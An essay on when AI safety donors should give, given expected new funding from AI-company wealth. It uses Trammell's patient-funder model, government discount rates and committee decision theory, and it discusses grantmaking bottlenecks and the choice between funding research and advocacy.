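In Trammell's model, a patient donor with $200,000 and a 10% discount rate should wait 14.5 years before spending if the field's only other funder has $10 million and a 30% discount rate. By then, the other funder has cut its spending from about $3 million a year to $39,000, and the donor takes over at $20,000 a year. Waiting is worthwhile because the cause has almost no funding at that point. Most people expect the opposite for AI safety.

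Trammell's framework can include third parties who fund the same cause, and adding them shortens the patient donor's wait quickly. The table assumes that the less patient funder spends 30% of its remaining budget each year, that savings earn nothing, and that the patient donor's gift is too small to change how much good an extra dollar does.

| Spending by outsiders | Best time for the patient donor to give |
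|---|---|
| $0.5 million every year | After 8.3 years |
| $1 million every year | After 6.0 years |
| $3 million every year | After 2.3 years |
| $6 million every year | At once |
| $1 million at first, rising 10% a year | After 2.7 years |
| $1 million at first, doubling every year | At once |

If outsiders spend a steady $1 million, the donor should still wait six years, because the less patient funder's decline makes money scarcer overall. If that $1 million instead doubles every year, as outside spending does in the high case for 2029, the same donor, with the same patience, should give immediately.

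If outsiders give nothing for three years and then $10 million a year, the best time for a patient donor to give is just before the outsiders start. Over those three years, the less patient funder's spending falls, which makes the donor's dollar 1.8 times as valuable, after discounting. When the outsiders start giving, that value drops by nearly nine-tenths. So a patient donor might reasonably wait for a while if existing funding is shrinking and the outsiders' start date is reliable.

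Neither condition seems to hold now. Berger told Smith that by late summer 2026 Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, and was on track to give $2 billion for the year. Those figures cover all its causes, so they are only weak evidence about AI safety. Still, the field's largest established donor is increasing its total spending just as new money approaches, whereas a patient funder in Trammell's model would wait until the others had finished spending.

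As before, a small donor should wait only if the return on savings minus the donor's discount rate exceeds the growth rate of others' spending. This condition always holds when a less patient funder pays alone, because that funder's spending grows at *r* minus a discount rate higher than the donor's. It usually fails when other funders enter late. With a return of 7% and a discount rate of 10%, the donor should give now even if others' spending stays level.

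The same condition appears in a case that Trammell mentions only in passing, where funders' income grows at a rate *g* and they can't borrow against it. Once they have no savings left, they can spend at most a fraction *r* − *g* of their total budget each year, where *r* is the rate of return and the budget includes future income. If returns are 7% and income grows by 2%, that limit is 5%. A patient funder who would like to spend 10% a year will then think that everyone, itself included, is spending too slowly. Trammell says this case leaves "little to analyze", because both funders should spend as fast as they can. It is the more relevant case for AI safety, and a donor with savings can spend ahead of their income, which the late entrants can't do.

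The advice could reverse again if the late entrants' money ran down. If they raise outside spending tenfold, then spend 10% a year from assets that earn 7%, their giving shrinks by about 3% a year. A donor with a return of 7% and a discount rate of 5% then gains about 5% a year by waiting after the peak, and would need 46 years to make up for the tenfold increase. A donor with a discount rate of 10% would never make it up. Waiting out the boom therefore makes sense only if it ends abruptly, as FTX's did.

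How much a minimum payout rule hurts a funder also depends on whether other funding is rising or falling. A small donor in Trammell's example would give up most of its budget to avoid the rule. But a small donor that expects outside spending to grow tenfold wants to pay out everything soon, so a minimum of 5% or 10% a year doesn't constrain it. The rule would hurt a large patient foundation more if it planned to spread its giving over many years or to keep a reserve in case the new money failed to arrive.

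The benefits of safety research also last, whereas those in the basic model end when spending stops. Trammell shows that this doesn't by itself remove the polarisation. A dollar spent on research today starts giving protection immediately, while a dollar saved for five years gives none until then but may buy more protection afterwards. The two streams of benefit cross only once, and Trammell proves that in such cases the less patient funder still spends first. He proves this only for funders who commit to their spending schedules at the same time, and he thinks a version in which they react to each other would be very complex.

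If research lasts, a small patient donor's reason to hurry is that AI may arrive before the late entrants do, and patience matters less than in Trammell's example. The 22% annual return that justified waiting in the stock model was already calculated for a donor with no time preference.

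## Why governments and AI companies start spending late

How much a small donor gains by acting early depends on how long governments and AI companies take to start spending. Models often represent that delay with a single discount rate, but governments and companies could be slow for at least four reasons. They may care less about later benefits, expect AI to arrive later than early funders do, lack the money or legal authority to act, or pay attention only after something goes wrong. Early funders need to know which reason applies because it affects how the delay will end.

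### Four reasons for delay

Both patience and impatience can delay safety spending. A patient funder with money set aside for safety waits while less patient ones pay, as in Trammell's two-funder model, so early spending by others prolongs the wait. If the less patient funder in the earlier example had $20 million instead of $10 million, the patient one would start after 4.7 years instead of 3.1. An impatient official choosing between safety research and road repairs may also wait, because research costs money now and protects people later. If the research prevents damage worth twice its cost, an official who discounts at 7% a year will reject it until the damage is about ten years away. At 3%, the official would accept it when the damage is about 23 years away. Early spending by others does not change the official's discount rate.

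Forecasts about AI's arrival are easy to mistake for time preference. In a flow model, the hazard rate *h* adds to the time preference *d*, so a benefit at time *t* counts for e^(−(*d* + *h*) × *t*) times as much as the same benefit now. An agency with a time preference of 5% that ignores AI's arrival would spend a fixed fund on the same schedule as one with no time preference and a hazard rate of 5%.

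Unlike time preference, a forecast can change with evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path, with a hazard rate of 14%, and an 80% chance that it is on a slow one, with a rate of 1%. The official's average hazard rate is 3.6%. A donor who puts the chance of the fast path at 80% has an average of 11.4%. If both then see evidence that is ten times as likely on the fast path, the official's rate rises to 10.3% and the donor's to 13.7%, which closes more than half the gap between them. The same evidence would not do this for two people who agree on the facts but care differently about the future. One can tell which explanation applies by looking at how an actor treats other long-term problems. Time preference should also affect decisions about flood defences and pensions, while a forecast about AI affects only decisions about AI.

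For an early funder, this makes the late entrants' start date uncertain. If they have a 20% chance of starting in any given year, the average wait is five years. With a 10% hazard rate and the usual tenfold jump in accumulated research, a dollar spent today is worth 0.40, and savings would have to return 25% a year to justify waiting. If the late entrants were certain to start in exactly five years, the required return would be 22%, so uncertainty about the date slightly strengthens the case for acting early.

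Other late entrants want to spend but have no budget or no mandate. The simplest model sets their spending at zero until a particular date, whatever their preferences. AI companies are closer to this case than you might expect from their present wealth. If Anthropic had spent a constant 6% of its total compute on safety, its safety compute would have grown about fivefold in a year without any change in the company's patience or forecasts. These delays give a small donor the clearest reason to spend first, and donors can often tell in advance when a delay will end because governments publish their budget calendars.

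Finally, spending may wait for an incident. Politicians have an electoral reason to wait. In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved roughly $15 in later damage. A model of this delay would include a jump in spending at a random date, perhaps followed by a fall as attention fades.

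That fall gives a donor a reason to save some money for later. Suppose an incident raises outside spending tenfold for two years, and spending then returns to its old level. In the flow model, a dollar is worth 1 before the incident and 0.1 during the boom. A dollar saved for three years at 7%, until the boom has passed, is worth about 0.9 after allowing for a 10% yearly chance that AI arrives first. Giving before the boom is therefore only slightly better than giving after it. A stock model favours waiting less, because the research done during the boom remains.

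### How patient are governments and donors?

Governments publish the rates at which they discount later benefits, but these rates include much more than time preference. The basic rate in the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, has been 3.5% a year. Only 0.5 points of that are pure time preference, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. Another 2 points reflect expected economic growth, since an extra pound matters less to richer people, and 1 point covers catastrophic risk, including a small premium for systemic risk.

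Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the British Treasury would cut its discount rate to 3%, with full details to follow in the October budget. Freeman and Groom (2026) had made this their main recommendation in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury. They kept pure time preference at 0.5% and lowered the growth forecast. They also proposed a special 1.5% rate for projects that protect society against severe, widespread losses, such as pandemic preparedness. AI safety research is not among their examples, but it could qualify if the Treasury accepted that its benefits would be largest when society was in deep trouble.

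The United States has moved in the other direction. In April 2025, within months of a change of president, the White House budget office revoked guidance from 2023 and restored a 1992 version that sets a standard discount rate of 7%, which gives less weight to future costs and benefits (OMB, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). The office that reviews federal regulations also uses 7% to compare costs that fall in different years (OIRA, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). Earlier guidance for regulations had used 2% (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*).

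The table shows how these rates affect the value of a benefit that takes 20 years to arrive. It also shows the longest delay in benefits at which a project would still be approved if those benefits were worth twice its cost.

| Official rate | Yearly rate | Present value of 100 due in 20 years | Longest acceptable wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulatory accounts | 7% | 26 | 10 years |
| UK, before the 2026 cut | 3.5% | 50 | 20 years |
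| US water projects, fiscal 2026 | 3.25% | 53 | 22 years |
| UK, announced in 2026 | 3% | 55 | 23 years |
| UK, proposed for pandemic preparedness and similar projects | 1.5%, then 1% after 30 years | 74 | 55 years |

The rate for water projects comes from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) and applied until the end of September. Since one government can use 3.25% for dams and 7% for regulations, these rates are better evidence of administrative rules than of how much officials care about the future. They still affect decisions. In a webinar for applicants to a federal programme that funds disaster preparation, the engineering firm Michael Baker International (2026) warned that a return to 7% meant projects would have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits". A safety institute's annual budget rarely has to pass such a test, so the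 official rates probably explain little of the delay in AI safety spending.

Donors' patience varies more widely. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community, *Time preferences for impact in the EA community*, by Jamie Elsey and David Moss for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In it, 44% of respondents reported no time preference, a quarter said the value of helping people declines by some percentage each year, and 17% said they were indifferent to timing within a generation but preferred to help the present one. Among the 88 who gave a percentage, the most common answer was 5% and the average was 6.8%, though a few answers of 80% or 100% pulled the average up.

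Rethink Priorities cautions that the question was complex and may have been hard to answer. Respondents were also supposed to ignore practical difficulties. One reader pointed out that future people will probably be richer, so the same nominal benefit might help them less. Someone who reported 5% for that reason was forecasting growth, as the British Treasury does, and might have no time preference at all.

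Economists who advise on public projects differ less in the rates of pure time preference they recommend. *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) uses a survey of 180 responses in which the median recommended rate was 0.53% and the mean 1.15%. The Green Book's 0.5% is close to the median, but the forecasts of Ord and one of his readers imply hazard rates almost ten percentage points apart. If governments and early safety donors have different effective discount rates, the cause is therefore more likely to be disagreement about when AI will arrive than about the value of future lives.

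### How a group with mixed patience decides

Ministers in one cabinet, or directors of one company, may have different rates and still need a single plan. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied a group that divides its income efficiently among its members at every date. Impatient members take a larger share early on, in return for a smaller one later. The group then behaves like a single person whose rate is a weighted average of the members' rates:

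group rate = Σ(δᵢ × *T*ᵢ) / Σ*T*ᵢ.

Here δᵢ is a member's rate and *T*ᵢ is their tolerance for changes in their own consumption. That tolerance normally rises with consumption. The patient members consume more as time passes, so the average moves towards the lowest rate in the group.

In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, a group has two members, who discount future benefits at 20% and 5% a year. If doubling consumption always adds the same benefit for each of them, and the impatient member starts with 80% of the income, the group's rate is 17% at first, 12% after ten years, 7.5% after 20 and 5.6% after 30. By then the group would treat one more year of delay almost as the patient member does. But because its rates are high in the early years, at the start it would value a benefit 30 years away at only about a fifth of what the patient member would.

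Their result requires members to take different shares at different times and to commit to the plan in advance. Protection from an AI catastrophe can't be divided that way, because everyone in a country gets the same amount at the same time. Jackson and Yariv (2011) study this kind of shared benefit in *Collective Dynamic Choice* and reach a less comfortable conclusion.

They imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever gives them the larger total benefit. Constantine values tomorrow's benefits at 0.5 of today's, and Patience at 0.8. Ten units each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are a day later, the ten units are worth 13 and the 15 units are worth 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day comes, they face the original choice and take the ten instead.

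A government that decides in this way could plan every year to start a serious safety programme the next year. Each member is consistent, since Constantine would always take the ten units and Patience would always wait, but a group that adds their preferences together keeps postponing. Jackson and Yariv prove more generally that if members' discount rates differ, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous opinions is either inconsistent over time or follows one member's preferences alone.

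People asked to choose for others behave similarly. In a laboratory experiment from *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), subjects chose payments for a group whose members had different discount rates. Three-quarters of the subjects favoured the present in this inconsistent way, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner (2018) objects that the theorem conflates consistency over time with other properties, in particular by assuming that the group starts afresh at each date and gives its members the same weights as before. A family could avoid the inconsistency by remembering that Constantine has already had his turn. But Millner and Heal accept the assumption for successive committees, since next year's legislators have little reason to honour their predecessors' bargains.

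A rule that requires everyone's consent can also protect a plan. Heal and Millner (2013) show in *Discounting under Disagreement* that a group's efficient plan is not consistent over time but is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members would not all agree to replace it. This favours multi-year settlements that one party can't reopen alone. Private funders who each control their own money have another advantage over a committee. Trammell finds that they can reach an efficient compromise because each can threaten to stop cooperating if another breaks the agreement.

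The 2018 study of committees compares two kinds of committee that foresee their successors will want to change course. Committees that add up their members' preferences know that later ones will not carry out their plans, so they see less point in saving and use up public assets too quickly, even by their own standards. Committees that vote each year on how much to spend follow their median member's plan. With the economists' survey rates, logarithmic returns, and members weighted so that a steady benefit counts equally for each, the first kind acts like a person with a rate of 1.15% and the voting kind like one with a rate of 0.53%. Safety research, which costs money now and brings benefits later, would do better under voting.

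Voting could also make a government start spending abruptly. Suppose 52 of 101 legislators have an effective rate of 1.5%, because they expect AI to be far off, and 49 have a rate of 14.5%. The median is 1.5%. If two of the first group change their forecasts and join the second, the median becomes 14.5%, while the average rises by only about a quarter of a point. Real legislatures bargain and have party leaders, so the change would rarely be this sharp, but a donor who tracks only average opinion could still miss how close a government is to acting.

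### What followed the 2023 summit and the 2026 incidents

Britain's spending fits the idea that public attention leads governments to spend, although no accident was involved. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT and a month after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park took place that November, so it can't have caused that commitment. The table lists money and promises separately for the year or so around the summit.

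| Date | Step | Money attached |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK announces the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million to start |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk | None |
| November 2023 | US announces an AI safety institute | None at first |
| March 2024 | Congress funds the US institute | Up to $10 million |
| April 2024 | Canada promises a safety institute | C$50 million over five years |
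| May 2024 | 16 companies sign safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul | No amounts |

American and Canadian funding together came to roughly $17 million a year, far less than Britain had promised before the summit. Canada's institute received about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package. The summit may still have mattered because it gave governments an occasion to create institutions, which then needed budgets. The American institute waited about four months for its first money from Congress.

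Attention then moved elsewhere. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French president promoted €109 billion of planned AI investment, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Both countries removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year. But the British institute kept a budget of about £66 million and had hired more than 100 technical staff, so a brief period of attention can lead to lasting spending if it creates an organisation with its own staff and budget.

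The agent incidents of 2026 are a better test of whether accidents lead to more safety spending. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some of its training. Managers can order a pause immediately, without a legislature's approval or a new budget. A pause gives safety researchers more time before the next model, but it doesn't necessarily fund more research, and the company can end it whenever it chooses.

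Evidence of lasting company spending would have to come from a measure such as the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety. That share was 6% in the month of the Hugging Face incident, so it can serve as an early baseline. If it is much higher in 2027, attention to the incidents would be a plausible reason. If it stays at 6% while total compute grows, Anthropic's safety spending will rise because the company has more money, regardless of the July incidents.

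On 28 October, Britain presented its first budget since the incidents. Cyprus Mail's *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households* (2026) reports that it included more than £20 billion for state finance institutions to encourage investment in AI, defence and green energy by the early 2030s, but mentions no new money for AI safety. That is weak evidence that there was none, because a news report could easily leave out a sum the size of the AI Security Institute's budget. One-off energy payments to households cost £2.6 billion, about 39 times the institute's budget. The government also had less to spend, since its margin for meeting its main fiscal target had shrunk from £24 billion to £15 billion. In August, a month after the Hugging Face incident, the institute still said that a second round of its Alignment Project was unlikely that year.

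Legislators have also sometimes acted before an accident. California passed its law on the safety of advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December, both before the agent incidents. These laws impose duties on developers, such as publishing safety plans, but do not fund research. They may still lead companies to hire safety staff, which would raise company spending even if government budgets do not grow.

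Four months is too short to judge how the 2026 incidents will affect public budgets, and early funders have to act before they know. Suppose an incident leads governments to promise a tenfold increase next year, and half of such promises result in appropriations. In the flow model, a dollar saved until next year is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55 of a dollar given now. Savings would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 in a year to justify waiting, compared with 10 if the money were already in the budget.

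## What early work does for later money, and what later money leaves out

A legislature can increase a research budget tenfold in a day, but finding enough people who can spend the money well takes years. The examples so far mostly depend on two assumptions, that a field can use every dollar it receives and that later funders will pay for the same work as early ones. If either assumption is false, some early work keeps or gains value because large funders are coming.

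### When a field has more money than it can use

Suppose, in Kaufman's example, that other donors give $10 million next year but the charity's field can use only $4 million of it well. The rest sits in bank accounts or goes to projects that achieve nothing. A donor who saved $200,000 for next year would add nothing, because the field would already have $6 million more than it could use well. If the donor instead spends the $200,000 this year to train researchers or hire managers, the field can use more of the $10 million well next year.

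Suppose each early dollar raises next year's limit by *b* dollars. The table shows the benefit in log units. The last column again uses a 70% chance that others give $10 million next year and a 30% chance that they give $1 million.

| Use of the $200,000 | Others give $10 million | Others give $1 million | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work this year | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Saved for next year | 0 | 0.182 | 0.055 |
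| Building capacity, *b* = 2 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Building capacity, *b* = 5 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Building capacity, *b* = 10 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.284 |

If the new money is certain to come, building capacity does more good than direct work when *b* is above 4. If the money has a 70% chance of coming, *b* must be above about 6. A training programme that costs $50,000 per researcher has a *b* of 4 if each researcher can then use $200,000 a year in pay and computing power. If half the trainees would have entered the field anyway, *b* falls to 2. But researchers can keep using money for years, so even with a *b* of 2, capacity building would add 0.286 log units in total over three years of surplus money, more than direct work does.

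The example probably exaggerates the harm from a low limit, because donors can save the money they can't use yet. If they would spend the surplus three years later anyway, building capacity now only lets them spend it sooner. In a stock model, this helps only if AI arrives within those three years, which has a probability of about 27% at a hazard rate of 10% a year.

### Which work belongs early

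In 2014, Ord argued that the best time to do work depends on its type. Direct work on a risk is best done close in time to the danger, when people can see what it looks like. Setting the field's direction, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting people are best done early, because their benefits last through all later years. For instance, someone who plans to take a degree should usually do it at the start of their career. Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

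Flexible resources, such as money, political influence and supporters, also suit the early years because they remain useful if the field turns out to have misjudged the problem. Ord made an exception for some early research, which can show whether a risk is real, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. Such research matters mainly for what it leads to.

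An expected inflow of money changes the value of each kind of work differently. Direct work done after the inflow loses value, as in Kaufman's example. Work that sets the field's research direction keeps its value. Suppose a tenth of next year's spending would go to a useless line of research, and work done this year reveals the mistake. Redirecting that tenth adds 0.105 log units whether the field spends $1 million or $10 million, for the same reason that arrival dates drop out of Cotton-Barratt's growth model. Training people and building organisations gain value if the field could not otherwise use the new money. Fundraising loses value if the money would have come anyway.

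Ord assumed most AI risk was 25 to 35 years away and suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from helping the movement grow, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so those stages would have to overlap.

### How fast can AI safety grow?

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, argued that organisations and talent are lagging far behind the new AI wealth. She calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for six Gates Foundations or 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that costs about $10 million a year. She conceded that American charities, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could probably absorb another $50 billion, but she doubted whether there were $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would want to fund.

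An article in Fortune (2026) objects that the 1.8 million existing American nonprofits can use the money without any new infrastructure. That holds for food banks and job training, but AI safety doesn't have thousands of established charities. Extending McAleese's estimates of the field's workforce gives about 1,400 full-time workers by spring 2026 and growth of roughly 40% a year, though a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks his figures miss many academics and company staff. At that rate, the workforce would be 2.7 times as large after three years, while spending outside the companies would grow eightfold over the same period in the high case for 2029.

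Some organisations can already handle large grants. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an essay written before Anthropic's listing, the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. Universities could also absorb more funding. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applications, and accepting the other 41 shortlisted proposals at its average grant would have required another £18 million.

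Grantmakers' own accounts suggest that AI safety grantmaking is limited most by the number of people who can judge proposals. One estimate is that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators. The team had tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Its staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and grantmaking capacity were not a limit, a 3.5-fold increase should have cut the value of the last dollar by about 70%. The team may be too generous in judging its own grants, but the result fits with good proposals having gone unfunded because too few people could review them.

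The same figure suggests that the $0.15 billion assumed earlier for all donors in 2026 was too low. If donors are spending twice that, outside spending in the high case grows about sixfold by 2029 instead of eightfold.

Hiring more grantmakers has proved difficult. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it had extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why such funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for effective altruist charities. One answer was that young applicants were fairly easy to find, but it was harder to find people with perhaps six years' experience who could manage others and devise a funding strategy. Coefficient Giving's post also mentions a shortage of people able to found organisations, although grantmakers with more time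 could look for founders.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. This is not independent confirmation, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Both organizations also have an interest in attracting applicants, though that doesn't explain why too few people applied.

Funders could also make better use of the grantmakers they have. *What's wrong with grantmaking* observes that applicants now have to identify what the field needs, design a project and propose themselves to run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three at once. If specialists worked out in advance which projects the field needed, a grantmaker would only have to decide whether a particular person could carry one out. A small donor could pay for that planning before the new money arrives.

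Berger similarly said at Asterisk's event in July that donors who can spend now should probably do so faster, to fill gaps before the new donors arrive and to build the infrastructure those donors will need.

### What company-linked donors may not fund

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that most AI safety money from Anthropic's staff will go to alignment research, tests that feed into the company's own safety rules, and pragmatic work on regulation. It says that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, are unlikely to receive much. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which might manage some of these donations.

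Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave this forecast some support. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led the 2026 revision of the company's safety rules. Transformer reported that he wrote on the forum LessWrong in favour of getting companies to adopt a growing number of safety measures that would not delay their work. He may sincerely think such work does the most good, but if his colleagues give on the same principle, research that would delay products will get little of their money.

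Independent scrutiny of the companies is a different problem. Anthropic recommends in its rules that outside bodies with no financial interest in the company review its safety claims. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits best suited to do this. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the question of what happens if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it.

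Some nonprofits already refuse such money. METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from the companies. As donors linked to AI companies become richer, a dollar from anyone else becomes worth more to groups like METR.

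A commenter in the 2025 discussion of Kaufman's post suggested that nonprofits limit the share of their budget that comes from people with large stakes in AI companies. If the limit were half the budget, each dollar from an outside donor would let a nonprofit accept another dollar from those donors, as long as someone was offering it. If the limit were a fifth, it would allow 25 cents. The same commenter worried that people would stop criticising the companies to avoid offending future donors, an effect that a count of grants would not reveal.

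Established funders leave gaps as well. By early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and groups in the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Coefficient Giving has called for other funders, and estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

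Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, alleges that Coefficient Giving does not fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A more charitable explanation is that Coefficient Giving doubts that campaigning for a pause will work. Either way, a small donor can conclude that Coefficient Giving will probably not fund the group.

If later funders leave something out, that matters more for what a small donor should fund than for when the donor should give. Suppose research and advocacy each receive $1 million this year, and next year research receives $10 million while advocacy still receives $1 million. A donor who cares equally about both, and whose savings earn nothing, should divide the money evenly between research now, advocacy now and advocacy next year, and give nothing to research next year. The donor has a reason to hurry with the research gift, but not with the advocacy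 gift unless a particular vote is coming up.

### Should small donors stop funding research?

*Stop donating to AI safety research* goes much further, recommending that donors who had planned to support research nonprofits give to lobbying and advocacy groups instead. It compares the more than $100 million that it says the AI industry spent on lobbying the American government in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group. It argues that a safety technique remains optional until a law requires companies to use it, so money for technical research can be wasted if nobody funds the political work.

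The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one group against a whole industry. An estimate mentioned earlier put safety advocates' total spending on American policy at around $10 million a year, which would make the ratio about ten to one instead of more than 300 to one. Some of the industry's lobbying was also about issues such as chip exports, on which companies don't all agree.

American tax law favours gifts to research nonprofits over gifts to lobbying groups. In the essay's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs them about $659,000. For the same cost, they could give only $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, which would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. This doesn't apply to people who give less than 0.5% of their income,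 because since 2026 they have received no federal deduction for gifts below that level.

Commenters on the essay mostly agreed that advocacy needed money. One pointed out that several 501(c)(3)s also do advocacy and are short of funds, and argued that the essay should have distinguished research from advocacy rather than one type of charity from another. Another corrected the essay's claim that Coefficient Giving had made only three policy grants in 2025, naming five more, each of at least $1 million. The essay's author explained that she had searched the grant database for the word "policy".

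Advocacy also has limits on how much money it can use. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about the risk of extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so a donor with $20,000 could not fund it. In Britain, there seemed to be a shortage of jobs rather than people. A commenter with five or six years of lobbying experience had found only one or two suitable AI safety openings in the previous six to twelve months. If others are in the same position, funding advocacy jobs would have a quick effect, because the people hired would not need training.

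Anthropic and its employees have already spent more on politics than the forecasts suggested. According to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns by the end of March 2026. The two biggest recipients were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote state laws on AI safety. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees make these donations as private citizens.

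OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that spent millions against Bores, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. People with large stakes in an AI company may therefore still fund politicians who want to regulate it.

Anthropic's corporate donations come with more restrictions. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company later said the money could not be used to influence federal elections, but it could still pay for public education and promoting safeguards. Small donors therefore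 have an advantage in funding election campaigns and calls for a pause, but much less of one in funding moderate lobbying for safety rules. *Stop donating to AI safety research* recommends one group that had received $20 million from Anthropic.

The essay's advice is best for donors who had planned to fund large research nonprofits that grantmakers already know, and weaker for someone who knows of a promising researcher whom no grantmaker has met. How neglected a cause is also matters less if the work does no good. A badly run campaign might turn legislators against safety rules, and a lobbyist's results are harder to judge than a researcher's.

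### Why building early can backfire

People who build a field early can lock in a bad direction. Senior researchers teach newcomers their own methods, and a grantmaker who has funded an approach for years may find it hard to drop. If an early training programme caused a tenth of next year's $10 million to go to useless work, the loss would be 0.105 log units, more than half of what the donor in Kaufman's example gains from direct work. Ord also warned that rapid growth could dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to collapse. These risks are a reason to teach general skills and fund several rival approaches instead of training everyone in the most fashionable one.

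The late entrants may also build capacity themselves. In the high case for 2029, Anthropic's shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation together would give $1.74 billion a year to AI safety. If each grant investigator handled $47 million a year, as at Coefficient Giving in 2025, they would need about 37 investigators. Some estimates put the whole field today at that size, but 37 is not many for foundations with hundreds of billions of dollars. Berger noted that the Gates Foundation has shown that a new foundation can grow to that scale, and Reich told the OpenAI Foundation not to be afraid to "staff up".

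The new foundations will probably recruit some of their grantmakers from existing funders. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, for example, came from Coefficient Giving. If that happens widely in AI safety, total grantmaking capacity will grow more slowly than the new foundations' staffs, and training more grantmakers now would be particularly useful. If the new foundations train people themselves, or use AI systems to help assess proposals, training done now will matter only for the year or two before those foundations are ready.

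Their priorities may also be broader than small donors fear. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his. Thousands of employees will choose for themselves, and the political donations show that some of them support strict rules. But neglected causes may still go unfunded, because many employees may give to malaria nets or local charities, leaving AI safety with less money than expected.

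### Work now, train, or join a late entrant?

New money reduces the value of a researcher's time less than it reduces the value of a donor's dollar. Suppose that each doubling of researchers or of money multiplies a field's output by a fixed factor, and that the value of output grows with its logarithm. The value of one more researcher then depends only on how many researchers there already are. If the workforce grows at 40% a year, a year of work in 2029 would be worth a little over a third as much as a year of work now. In the high case, a dollar in 2029 would be worth about an eighth as much as a dollar now.

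Growth in the workforce still raises the productivity gain needed to justify a year of training. Suppose the hazard rate is 10%, the workforce grows at 40% a year for three years and then stops growing, and each year's work has its own diminishing returns. A researcher who trains for a year gives up this year's work, worth 1, to be more productive in later years, whose work is worth about 3.7 in total. The training therefore has to raise the researcher's productivity by at least 27%, compared with 11% if the workforce did not grow. A beginner could easily gain 27% from a good programme, but an experienced researcher who wants a second degree may not.

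Someone able to supervise others or run an organisation has more reason to do so now, because this work helps the field use money that would otherwise sit unspent. The same goes for an experienced researcher who could become a grantmaker. The benefit is the difference between the grants an investigator makes and what would have happened to the money without that person, not the full $47 million a year the investigator might direct.

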